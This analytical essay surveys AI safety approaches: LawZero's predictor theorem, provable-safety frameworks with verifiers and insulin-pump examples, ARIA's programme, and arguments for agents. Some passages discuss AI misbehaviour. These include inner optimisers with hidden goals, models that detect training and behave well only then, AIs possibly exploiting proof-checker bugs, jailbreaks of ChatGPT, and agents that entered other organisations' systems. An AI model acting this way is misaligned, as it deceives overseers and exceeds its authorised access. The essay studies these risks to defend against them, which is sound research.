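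- **C_bad** is a measure of how much training can make things worse. It is a ceiling on the number of times by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

The chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell. This is because training lands in some band, the chance of a dangerous Predictor within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the average over the bands cannot exceed that limit. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training can raise that fraction at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million.

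The theorem is true, but its usefulness depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one in practice.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users who were healthy at the start. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to approve 100 bad conversation turns for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

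Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network because all its answers come from the same weights. A single misconception, for example that slowly growing emotional dependence is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once without any planning. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. They would count such a systematic misreading as dangerous and expect it to be rare, but they say that nobody has established that rarity for a specific scenario.

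### The bound in numbers

In one special case the rarity can be calculated. Picture each Predictor in a loss band as a point on a sphere with d dimensions, where d is roughly the number of questions it can answer and the point's direction describes how its errors are spread among them. A particular harm depends on m of these dimensions. A Predictor becomes dangerous once a share v of its total squared error falls on them. If all directions are equally likely (the isotropic case), the typical share is m/d. For any v above that, the dangerous fraction is at most

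exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v ÷ (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) ÷ (1 − m/d)).

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. If d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.05, the typical share is 0.01, so a dangerous Predictor has to concentrate its errors five times as much as usual. D is then about 0.0413, and the bound is about e⁻²⁰⁶, or less than one in 10⁸⁹.

Training can use up this margin. The optimiser responds to features such as the size of the gradients, which determine how the network is adjusted, and these features may correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues write K for the logarithm of the largest enrichment that can result. Ignoring two smaller corrections, the bound after training is e^(K − 206). This is still negligible at K = 100, where it equals e⁻¹⁰⁶, but at K = 206 it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 1.

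An enrichment of e²⁰⁶ requires only about an eightfold increase in the likelihood of each of 100 independent errors, because 8¹⁰⁰ is about e²⁰⁸. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow roughly in proportion to m. In this example, this growth is reassuring only if K stays below about two per dimension of harm, and they have not measured K.

They put most weight on the fact that d would be astronomically large in a real system while m would not. How much that helps depends on what happens to v:

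| d | m | v | Bound before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 | about e⁻²⁰⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.05 | about e⁻¹³¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0005 | about e⁻²⁰² |

If a dangerous Predictor must put 5% of its error on the harmful dimensions, a larger d makes it extremely rare. But it seems more natural to assume that a dangerous Predictor gets a fixed set of answers wrong by a fixed amount. With a hundred times as many questions and the same average error, those wrong answers make up a hundredth of their former share of the error, and the larger d gains almost nothing. There is still room for optimism, because lowering the average error increases these wrong answers' share of it, which raises v and strengthens the bound.

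Real loss bands are not spheres either, so dangerous Predictors could be far more common than in the isotropic case if harmful errors lie in directions the loss barely penalises. LawZero would therefore give safety questions a guaranteed weight in training. Researchers could also train many networks and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, although finding none would not prove it.

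### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem covers only harm that results from coordinated errors by the Predictor itself. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an accurate Predictor, or ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial queries, which people craft to fool the system, although they expect contextualization to help somewhat. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page would reach the Predictor only as a record of what the page contained.

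The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent built by putting a scaffold around the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. These are large exclusions because the Predictor's makers want to use it as a guardrail on agents.

A subtler limit is that the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates rather than by actual outcomes. If nothing in the data suggests that a certain experiment could start an epidemic, an ideal Predictor would approve the experiment and still count as safe under the theorem.

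Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose a harm starts with a one-in-a-million chance, and the system releases 100 answers that each raise the harm's log-odds by just under 0.1, the guardrail's threshold in this example. If the increases add up, the chance ends at about 2%. Bengio and colleagues make a separate assumption that this does not happen, and suggest that designers could give the system a total risk budget covering all its answers.

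### Hidden knowledge and hidden goals

The most damaging objections come from researchers outside LawZero who were writing about AI in general, years before the theorem. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has when people can't check its answers. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have detected the theft. But during training, reporting whether the diamond was there and reporting what a person watching the camera would believe earned the same score on every question that people could check. The AI may have learned to report what the person would believe.

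LawZero's design helps with this because it lets people ask whether X is true separately from whether an expert would say X. The probability also depends on the Explainer's stated reasons, so reasons that don't support the conclusion raise the loss. But having a separate sentence for whether X is true does not guarantee that the network interprets it correctly. "The diamond is there" might come to mean "every observer would conclude that the diamond is there". Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would have to fit countless paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, and would explain the data worse and at greater length than the plain meaning. This argument is persuasive for diamonds but less so for questions that no person can check, where a superhuman predictor would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues concede that the problem is only partly solved and that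 a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training might produce an inner optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one training was meant to instil. Such a system could give good answers until bad ones served its goal better. Bengio and colleagues answer that the theorem does not depend on where dangerous errors come from. To do harm, an inner optimiser must still underestimate risk in a coordinated way, which puts it in the rare dangerous set, and nothing in the training rewards that.

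The reply is weaker than it looks, because R_shell would be tiny whether or not training tends to create competent planners. R_shell is a count over random networks, and almost none of those are competent planners of any kind. An inner optimiser would also produce thousands of coordinated errors from one compact mechanism, so the errors would not require thousands of separate accidents. The reply therefore depends entirely on C_bad being small. The reason to think it is small is that consequence-invariant training does not directly push the predictor towards danger. This removes the best-understood cause of unwanted goals, which is a real advantage over reinforcement learning, but it does not rule out other causes.

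Another worry is that the posterior might assign high probability to an explanation in which a hidden schemer produced the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model can describe a schemer without being one. They add that such an explanation should be visible in the Explainer's output and would raise the Predictor's estimates of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

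Yudkowsky's example of a forecast that starts a bank run is a particular problem for a system judged only on accuracy. Suppose that if the system publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is in fact 5%. If it publishes 90% instead, the forecast starts a run that makes the chance 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the harmless one.

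LawZero proposes splitting the job between the Predictor and the scaffold. The Predictor only answers hypothetical questions such as "if the system announced 5%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The scaffold compares the answers, finds the forecasts that would remain accurate once announced, and picks one by a written rule, for example the one with the least predicted harm. If no forecast would remain accurate, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. Its choice still influences events, but it follows code that people wrote and can read. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

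The Predictor also has to be kept from steering events through its answers. In a toy case from Bengio and colleagues, a counter moves one step left or right each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor gives, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. The Predictor could give 70% whenever the counter is below +10 and 30% whenever it is above. Its predictions would be perfectly accurate, but they would also push the counter to +10.

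A fully consequence-invariant Predictor could not pull the counter towards +10 from every position. If someone swaps futures that are equivalent under the prior, its answers must stay the same apart from the relabelling. Left and right are mirror images in this world, so if the Predictor pushes the counter right at −3, it must push it left by the same amount at +3. It can still hold the counter at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

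The protection depends on how symmetric the possible outcomes are. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, are not symmetric, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many useful symmetries exist in the real world. They also impose the condition on the training process and not on the finished Predictor, which could violate it by making lopsided errors.

### Approximation

Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over every possible explanation of the world, so the accuracy claims hold only as data and computing power approach infinity, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. For real systems, they recommend safety margins and more frequent abstention. They also argue that a poor approximation causes errors and uncertainty but does not give the Predictor a reason to steer the world.

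That seems right, but setting a margin requires knowing how large the error is, which they leave to future work. Their guarantee against overconfidence also applies only to the questions the system usually gets. The system could still be badly overconfident on rare questions, where a guardrail against catastrophe would be most needed.

### What LawZero has built so far

By late 2026 LawZero had published far more theory than experiment. The July paper contains no tests of a working system. Only one of the three papers LawZero describes on its research page reports experiments, and these used other developers' models. LawZero's researchers masked part of the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a chosen sentence. They then asked each model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence,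 often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. Since developers have used masking during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use such traces to recognise that it is being trained, which could allow it to behave well only during training. The results give more reason to worry about present methods, but they are not evidence that the Scientist AI would work.

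LawZero has grown quickly, although its budget is small next to those of the leading AI companies. SiliconANGLE reported that it launched in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio told Axios would last about 18 months. Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025) reported that by August it had raised more than US$35 million and won a grant from the Gates Foundation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

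The largest commitment came on 16 September, when LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Riehl (2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

LawZero will need the computing power, because a Predictor that starts from a random network cannot reuse the expensive training of an existing model. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which an existing language model is trained further with their objective and contextualized data. The result would not meet their safety conditions, but it could show whether the method makes a model more honest and how much ability the model loses.

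## The case for systems whose safety can be proved

LawZero's safety theorem concerns what training does to a network, so it depends on two quantities that nobody can compute. Supporters of formal verification would rather not depend on the network at all. They think people can use the work of an AI they don't trust, even one with hidden goals, if every output comes with a guarantee they can check for themselves.

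*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed account of this idea and argues that testing cannot provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Engineers once had similar trouble with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

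### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. No output is released until it has passed the verifier's check.

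Suppose that an AI of unknown quality decides how much insulin a pump gives to someone with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low, so the specification is that glucose never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. Insulin takes hours to work, so the pump keeps track of I, the number of units already in the body that have yet to act. The world model, with made-up figures, contains three assumptions:

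- Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 40.
- Nothing except insulin lowers glucose.
- The sensor's reading, M, is never more than 20 too high.

The verifier allows a new dose of u units only if

M − 20 − 40 × (I + u) ≥ 70.

Glucose would therefore stay at 70 or above even if the sensor read 20 too high, all the insulin acted at full strength and the patient ate nothing more. If the reading is 180 and 1.5 units are still active, the largest permitted dose is 0.75 units, so the pump rejects a command from the AI to deliver two.

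A short proof shows that this rule keeps the patient's glucose at 70 or above indefinitely. Let the floor be the true glucose level minus 40 × I, which is the lowest that glucose could go if the pump gave no more insulin. When a unit of insulin acts, glucose falls by at most 40, but I also falls by one, so the floor does not drop. Food can only raise it. A new dose lowers the floor, but the verifier refuses any dose that would take it below 70. So if the floor starts at 70 or above, it stays there, and glucose is never below the floor. The proof assumes nothing about how the AI chooses its doses, so it holds however capable or malicious the AI is.

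The proof depends on its assumptions, and hard exercise could make them false. If exercise made each unit of insulin lower glucose by 60, a patient with a true level of 160 and 2.25 active units would fall to 25, which is life-threatening, even though the verifier had approved every dose and the proof contained no mistake.

The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy it and eventually kill the patient. The designers would have to add an upper limit on glucose. No pump can guarantee that limit for a person who might eat anything, so they would also need an assumption about meals.

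Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for a faulty model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is only about 90%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from errors in the model. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires an ε of about one in ten million.

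They would therefore add a monitor that checks, while the system runs, whether events still fit the model. If glucose fell faster than the model allows, the pump would stop giving insulin and sound an alarm. But switching off isn't always safe. A self-driving car in traffic needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe stop, and people have to be able to trust the backup too.

### How strong a guarantee is

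Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts separately, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
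| Safety specification | 0: no specification | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The insulin pump would score 3 for its world model if doctors had audited it, 3 for its specification and 10 for its verifier. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can show, after limited work, how much it has left unchecked, and a level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Ordinary safety tests score between 1 and 4.

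A high grade for the verifier can be misleading on its own. If the pump's world model were a neural network that simulated patients, a level 10 proof would show only that the pump was safe for the simulated patients.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case, without trying to predict which one will happen. The pump's proof already does this for meals, since it holds whatever the patient eats. The drawback is that the pump has to withhold doses that would have been safe with the lunch the patient was about to have.

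### Proof as the only path

Tegmark's stricter view, that only proof is enough, comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), an earlier paper he wrote with Omohundro. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and rewrites them as proof-carrying code, software with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would run only this code, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would act only with a proof of safety. A terrorist trying to make and spread a virus would then face separate barriers at the design program, the data centre, the laboratory and the drone.

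Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the final systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other software would then extract the method as readable code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted a Python program from a network trained to add numbers. Researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

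It is unclear how far this approach can extend beyond arithmetic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it in its research agenda, but notes that a physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket and cannot write down how they recognise their own mother. Much of what general models do may be similarly hard to write down.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety requires proof. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful hostile AI may find.

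This is right for a fully described computer, which has a finite number of states. But if the property concerns the outside world, a proof may be missing only because the axioms leave out a relevant fact, such as how a virus enters a cell. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the proof in a reasonable time. So although it gives a good reason to want proofs, it doesn't show that we should expect them for the properties that matter most.

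The later paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with Dalrymple takes a milder position. It presents formal guarantees as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing, and it acknowledges that there may be other ways to obtain a guarantee.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

The best evidence for the general idea comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that no paper came with it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

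They could do this so quickly because the specification was exact and already existed. The formal statement, which fits on one line, is that every input at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had reported a formal version from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not have adjusted the statement to suit their proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem they had proved was the one in Mathlib.

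Checking the proof also took little computing time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker called con-leche checked the whole exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A separately written checker took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Sutherland ran these checks with help from Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but that doesn't make them circular. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

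Proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that during 2026 AI models found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, and in other checkers. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try to without being asked. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

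People still had to read the statement of the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause, along with statements that Alpöge's release added about a related family of functions. In two of the added statements, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros, so changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make them false. People would have noticed that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made a statement too weak would have been more dangerous, because the proof would still have passed every check while establishing much less than readers thought.

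Some software work is nearly as well suited to proof. When an AI translates a program from one language into another, the old program can serve as most of the specification, because the new one has to behave the same way. But if a customer asks for a better booking system, nobody has an exact description of what "better" means.

In biology, the question may be clear but the facts needed to answer it are missing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which somebody has to measure. In politics, people disagree about the specification itself, for example about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

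### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. In 2021 NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars using software that engineers had formally verified. They had proved that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and by that estimate perfect code would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

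Dickson's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells, possibly for years of simulated time. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body, and a Google team's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

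One reader replied that Dickson was attacking an extreme version of the idea, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that provably cannot make specific pathogens. That is far easier, since the machine only has to compare each order with a list. But a list offers little protection against a new virus designed by an AI, which is the case people fear most. Dickson's criticism is also fair when applied to another system Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which would verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

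Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the charge that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where outsiders can challenge them. This reply works well against anyone who claims a different kind of guarantee, but it is less convincing as an argument against testing, because a real-world test can reveal a problem that nobody thought to put in the model.

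Proponents of provable safety also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But a proof has to cover every plan, which is harder than finding one that works and correcting it along the way, as an attacker can. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model of the world.

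Another disagreement is about whether known physics is a reliable basis for a proof. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, says that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Even if that is true, it may not help much in practice. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody who knew only quantum field theory could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers mostly use rules measured at the scale they work on, and the errors in those rules carry over to any proof that starts from them.

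Specifying harm may be even harder than modeling the world. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone would prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world might break. Designers can use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a powerful AI may find harmful actions that score well on it. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help people find cases where two draft specifications disagree.

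In the same discussion, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attack by AI. Verification seems much more promising for this, because a rule such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials" is easy to state. Such protection would not stop a hostile AI from acting outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and that the risk is greatest in the years before everything has been secured.

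A buyer would also have to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson argues that this would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This would help protect against later tampering, but people would still need to verify that the factory had built the device as described.

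Hatfield-Dodds doubts that conventional software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. This is still a conjecture, and a program that adds numbers is weak evidence for it. The amount of work needed to write proofs has also been an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to fall over time, because developers could reuse specifications and methods from one system to the next.

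### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this approach through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has been running since mid-2024 and was first led by Dalrymple. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

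The agency has since changed both the method and the goal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced the cancellation of a plan to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's verification tools. Dalrymple explained that the leading general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. This conclusion is awkward for advocates of specialised systems because it came from a programme devoted to safe design.

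Nora Ammann published the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026, after taking over as director. It moves the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into the tools themselves. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. As a precedent, verified software in an earlier American military programme withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce the proofs needed to verify software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android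 devices. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027.

This change is sensible but less ambitious. A secure firewall makes it harder for an AI to break into a power station, which is valuable whoever built the AI. But it does not make the AI itself safe or require developers to use a gatekeeper.

The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They take cryptography as their model. Codemakers used to patch their codes each time somebody broke one, until researchers defined exactly what "secure" meant and invented methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI hopes to do the same for the safety of superintelligence, and also to prove which kinds of safety are impossible.

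The comparison with cryptography is encouraging but imperfect, because cryptographers could define a secret message without describing the people who would read it, while a definition of safe superintelligence may have to include its effects on people. RESI has not yet settled the topics of its working groups, so it has no results to judge.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon write the proofs their plan required. By then, one system had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. The Riemann proof shows that AI has moved far beyond that, and for some purposes this progress has removed the main obstacle.

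Making proofs easier to produce helps a great deal when most of the difficulty is in the proof, as it is for a firewall. A firewall works in a digital world with known rules, and its designers can state fairly briefly what it must never let through. For an insulin pump, the proof takes only a paragraph. The hard part is finding out how strongly insulin acts in a particular patient during exercise, which a better theorem prover cannot measure.

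A power grid run by a neural network is in between. Ammann expects that a direct proof of stability may not be feasible, but an AI could search for a certificate, a mathematical function that does the same job as the pump's floor. Finding a certificate might take enormous effort, but checking it would take much less. The engineers would still have to supply a realistic model of the grid.

Dickson partly predicted this pattern, accepting that AI would help with proofs but not expecting it to help much with models and specifications before superintelligence. That now looks too pessimistic, since current AI can at least draft both. But people will then depend on those drafts, and a proof checker that catches false proofs cannot detect that an AI has left exercise out of the model of the patient. Ammann accepts that the value of AI here still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it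 is, and her programme is paying for tools that help people find hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

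## The case for building general agents

People who favour general agents can accept that tools, predictors and provable systems would be safer, and still think that agents would outcompete them by being more useful to customers and more intelligent. They may also think that developers can make agents safe enough, in which case a careful developer who chose not to build them would mostly be leaving the work to careless developers.

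### The cost of a person in the loop

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated) makes the best-known argument that tool AIs would lose to agents. Its first point is that human involvement limits speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI works on a job for nine hours and a person then checks the result for one. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, but the whole job still takes more than an hour. A competitor with the same AI who skips the check finishes about 12 times faster. Branwen's own example is high-speed trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed.

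Human checks also become less valuable as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's last economic premise is that people want advice only as a means to results. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route would rather already be at the destination. YouTube once chose videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". This ability to lead users is a strong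 commercial argument for agents, but it is also what worries people about them.

For software, these premises have held up well. Companies sell coding agents that work alone for hours, and nobody could have read all the messages that OpenAI's theorem-proving agents exchanged. But in both cases a computer can check much of the finished work by running tests or verifying a proof, so a person who approves each step adds little. Elsewhere, Amdahl's law can favour keeping people involved. If a vaccine needs five years of trials and people spend a total of ten weeks approving steps, removing them would shorten the project by less than 4%, which is too little to justify much extra risk.

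### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Branwen's more original claim is that tools would also fall behind in intelligence. His proof is that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. He adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. The agents that entered other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 had evidently not learned this. The proof also compares only ability, so it doesn't settle whether agents or tools should be allowed.

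The rest of the argument is that a system can learn from less data if it chooses that data itself. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It needs roughly a thousand test results if the temperatures are random, but only about ten if it chooses each temperature itself, because it can halve the remaining range every time. Branwen finds versions of this advantage at every level of a neural network's work.

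| What the system chooses | How the choice helps | Whether it needs a goal in the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | It spends less effort on irrelevant material | No |
| How long to compute before answering | Hard questions get more work than easy ones | No |
| Which examples to learn from | It learns more from each example | Not if it chooses from stored data |
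| How to design and train a network | It finds designs that people would miss | Not for a limited search, though open-ended research comes closer |
| What to try in the world | It can discover things that nobody has recorded | Usually |

Developers now use most of these. The first is attention, the basis of nearly all current language models. The second resembles the step-by-step reasoning that companies now train models to do. On the third, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AI is plausibly already creating or selecting better training data for later models. They also expect that developers who run short of good human data could train on data that agents generate through their own interactions.

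The evidence on AI designing AI is more mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

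Branwen's argument defines "agency" too broadly. A system that selects which words in a sentence to weight most heavily isn't an agent in the sense that matters for loss of control. LawZero's Predictor could probably use attention, spend longer on hard questions and learn from well-chosen records without anyone rewarding it for its effects on the world. Branwen has shown that an intelligent system must make many choices, but not that it must have goals for anything outside its own calculations.

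Branwen's argument is strongest for the last row of the table. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had recorded. Branwen also points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data from experts contains little about what happens after such mistakes. A Go program trained only on good players' games can fail badly against a strategy that no good player would try. A tool that is safe in the sense that it isn't an agent could therefore still be dangerous because it performs badly outside routine use.

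A predictor could learn from records of experiments run by people, or even by other agents, and LawZero would allow such records into a new training run. That should narrow the gap. But somebody still has to choose the experiments, and a system that waits for people to choose them will learn more slowly than one that tries things itself.

### The intelligence forklift

One reply to Branwen is that a language model gets nearly all of its intelligence by predicting a fixed body of text. On this account, 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5 went into the pretrained predictor, or "intelligence forklift", and a light adapter on top turned it into a useful chatbot. People who hold this view expect systems to specialise, with large static predictors supplying most of the intelligence and agents drawing on it. They accept that companies will build agents, and they don't insist that a person approve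 every action.

The later history of reasoning models partly supports both sides. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up this kind of training, which he describes as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". If training unlocked a capability, the pretrained model must in some sense already have had it, as the forklift argument suggests. But prediction alone hadn't brought it out, and three years later the resulting models can operate computers and carry out research projects.

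The figure of 99.9% is also old, and companies have since put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning. Even when it was accurate, it measured only the amount of computing, and reinforcement learning can use a small share of that and still determine what a model does with its abilities.

If agency really is a thin layer on top of a predictor, a predictor without it would keep most of the intelligence, which supports the case for tools. But anyone who obtained the predictor could easily add agency with a scaffold or a little more training. Prediction alone may also limit how capable a tool can become. Learning to predict human moves took AlphaGo to roughly the level of the people it learned from, and a predictor of scientific text might stop somewhere near the level of the best scientists. It could go further by combining what different people know, but nobody has yet shown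 how much further.

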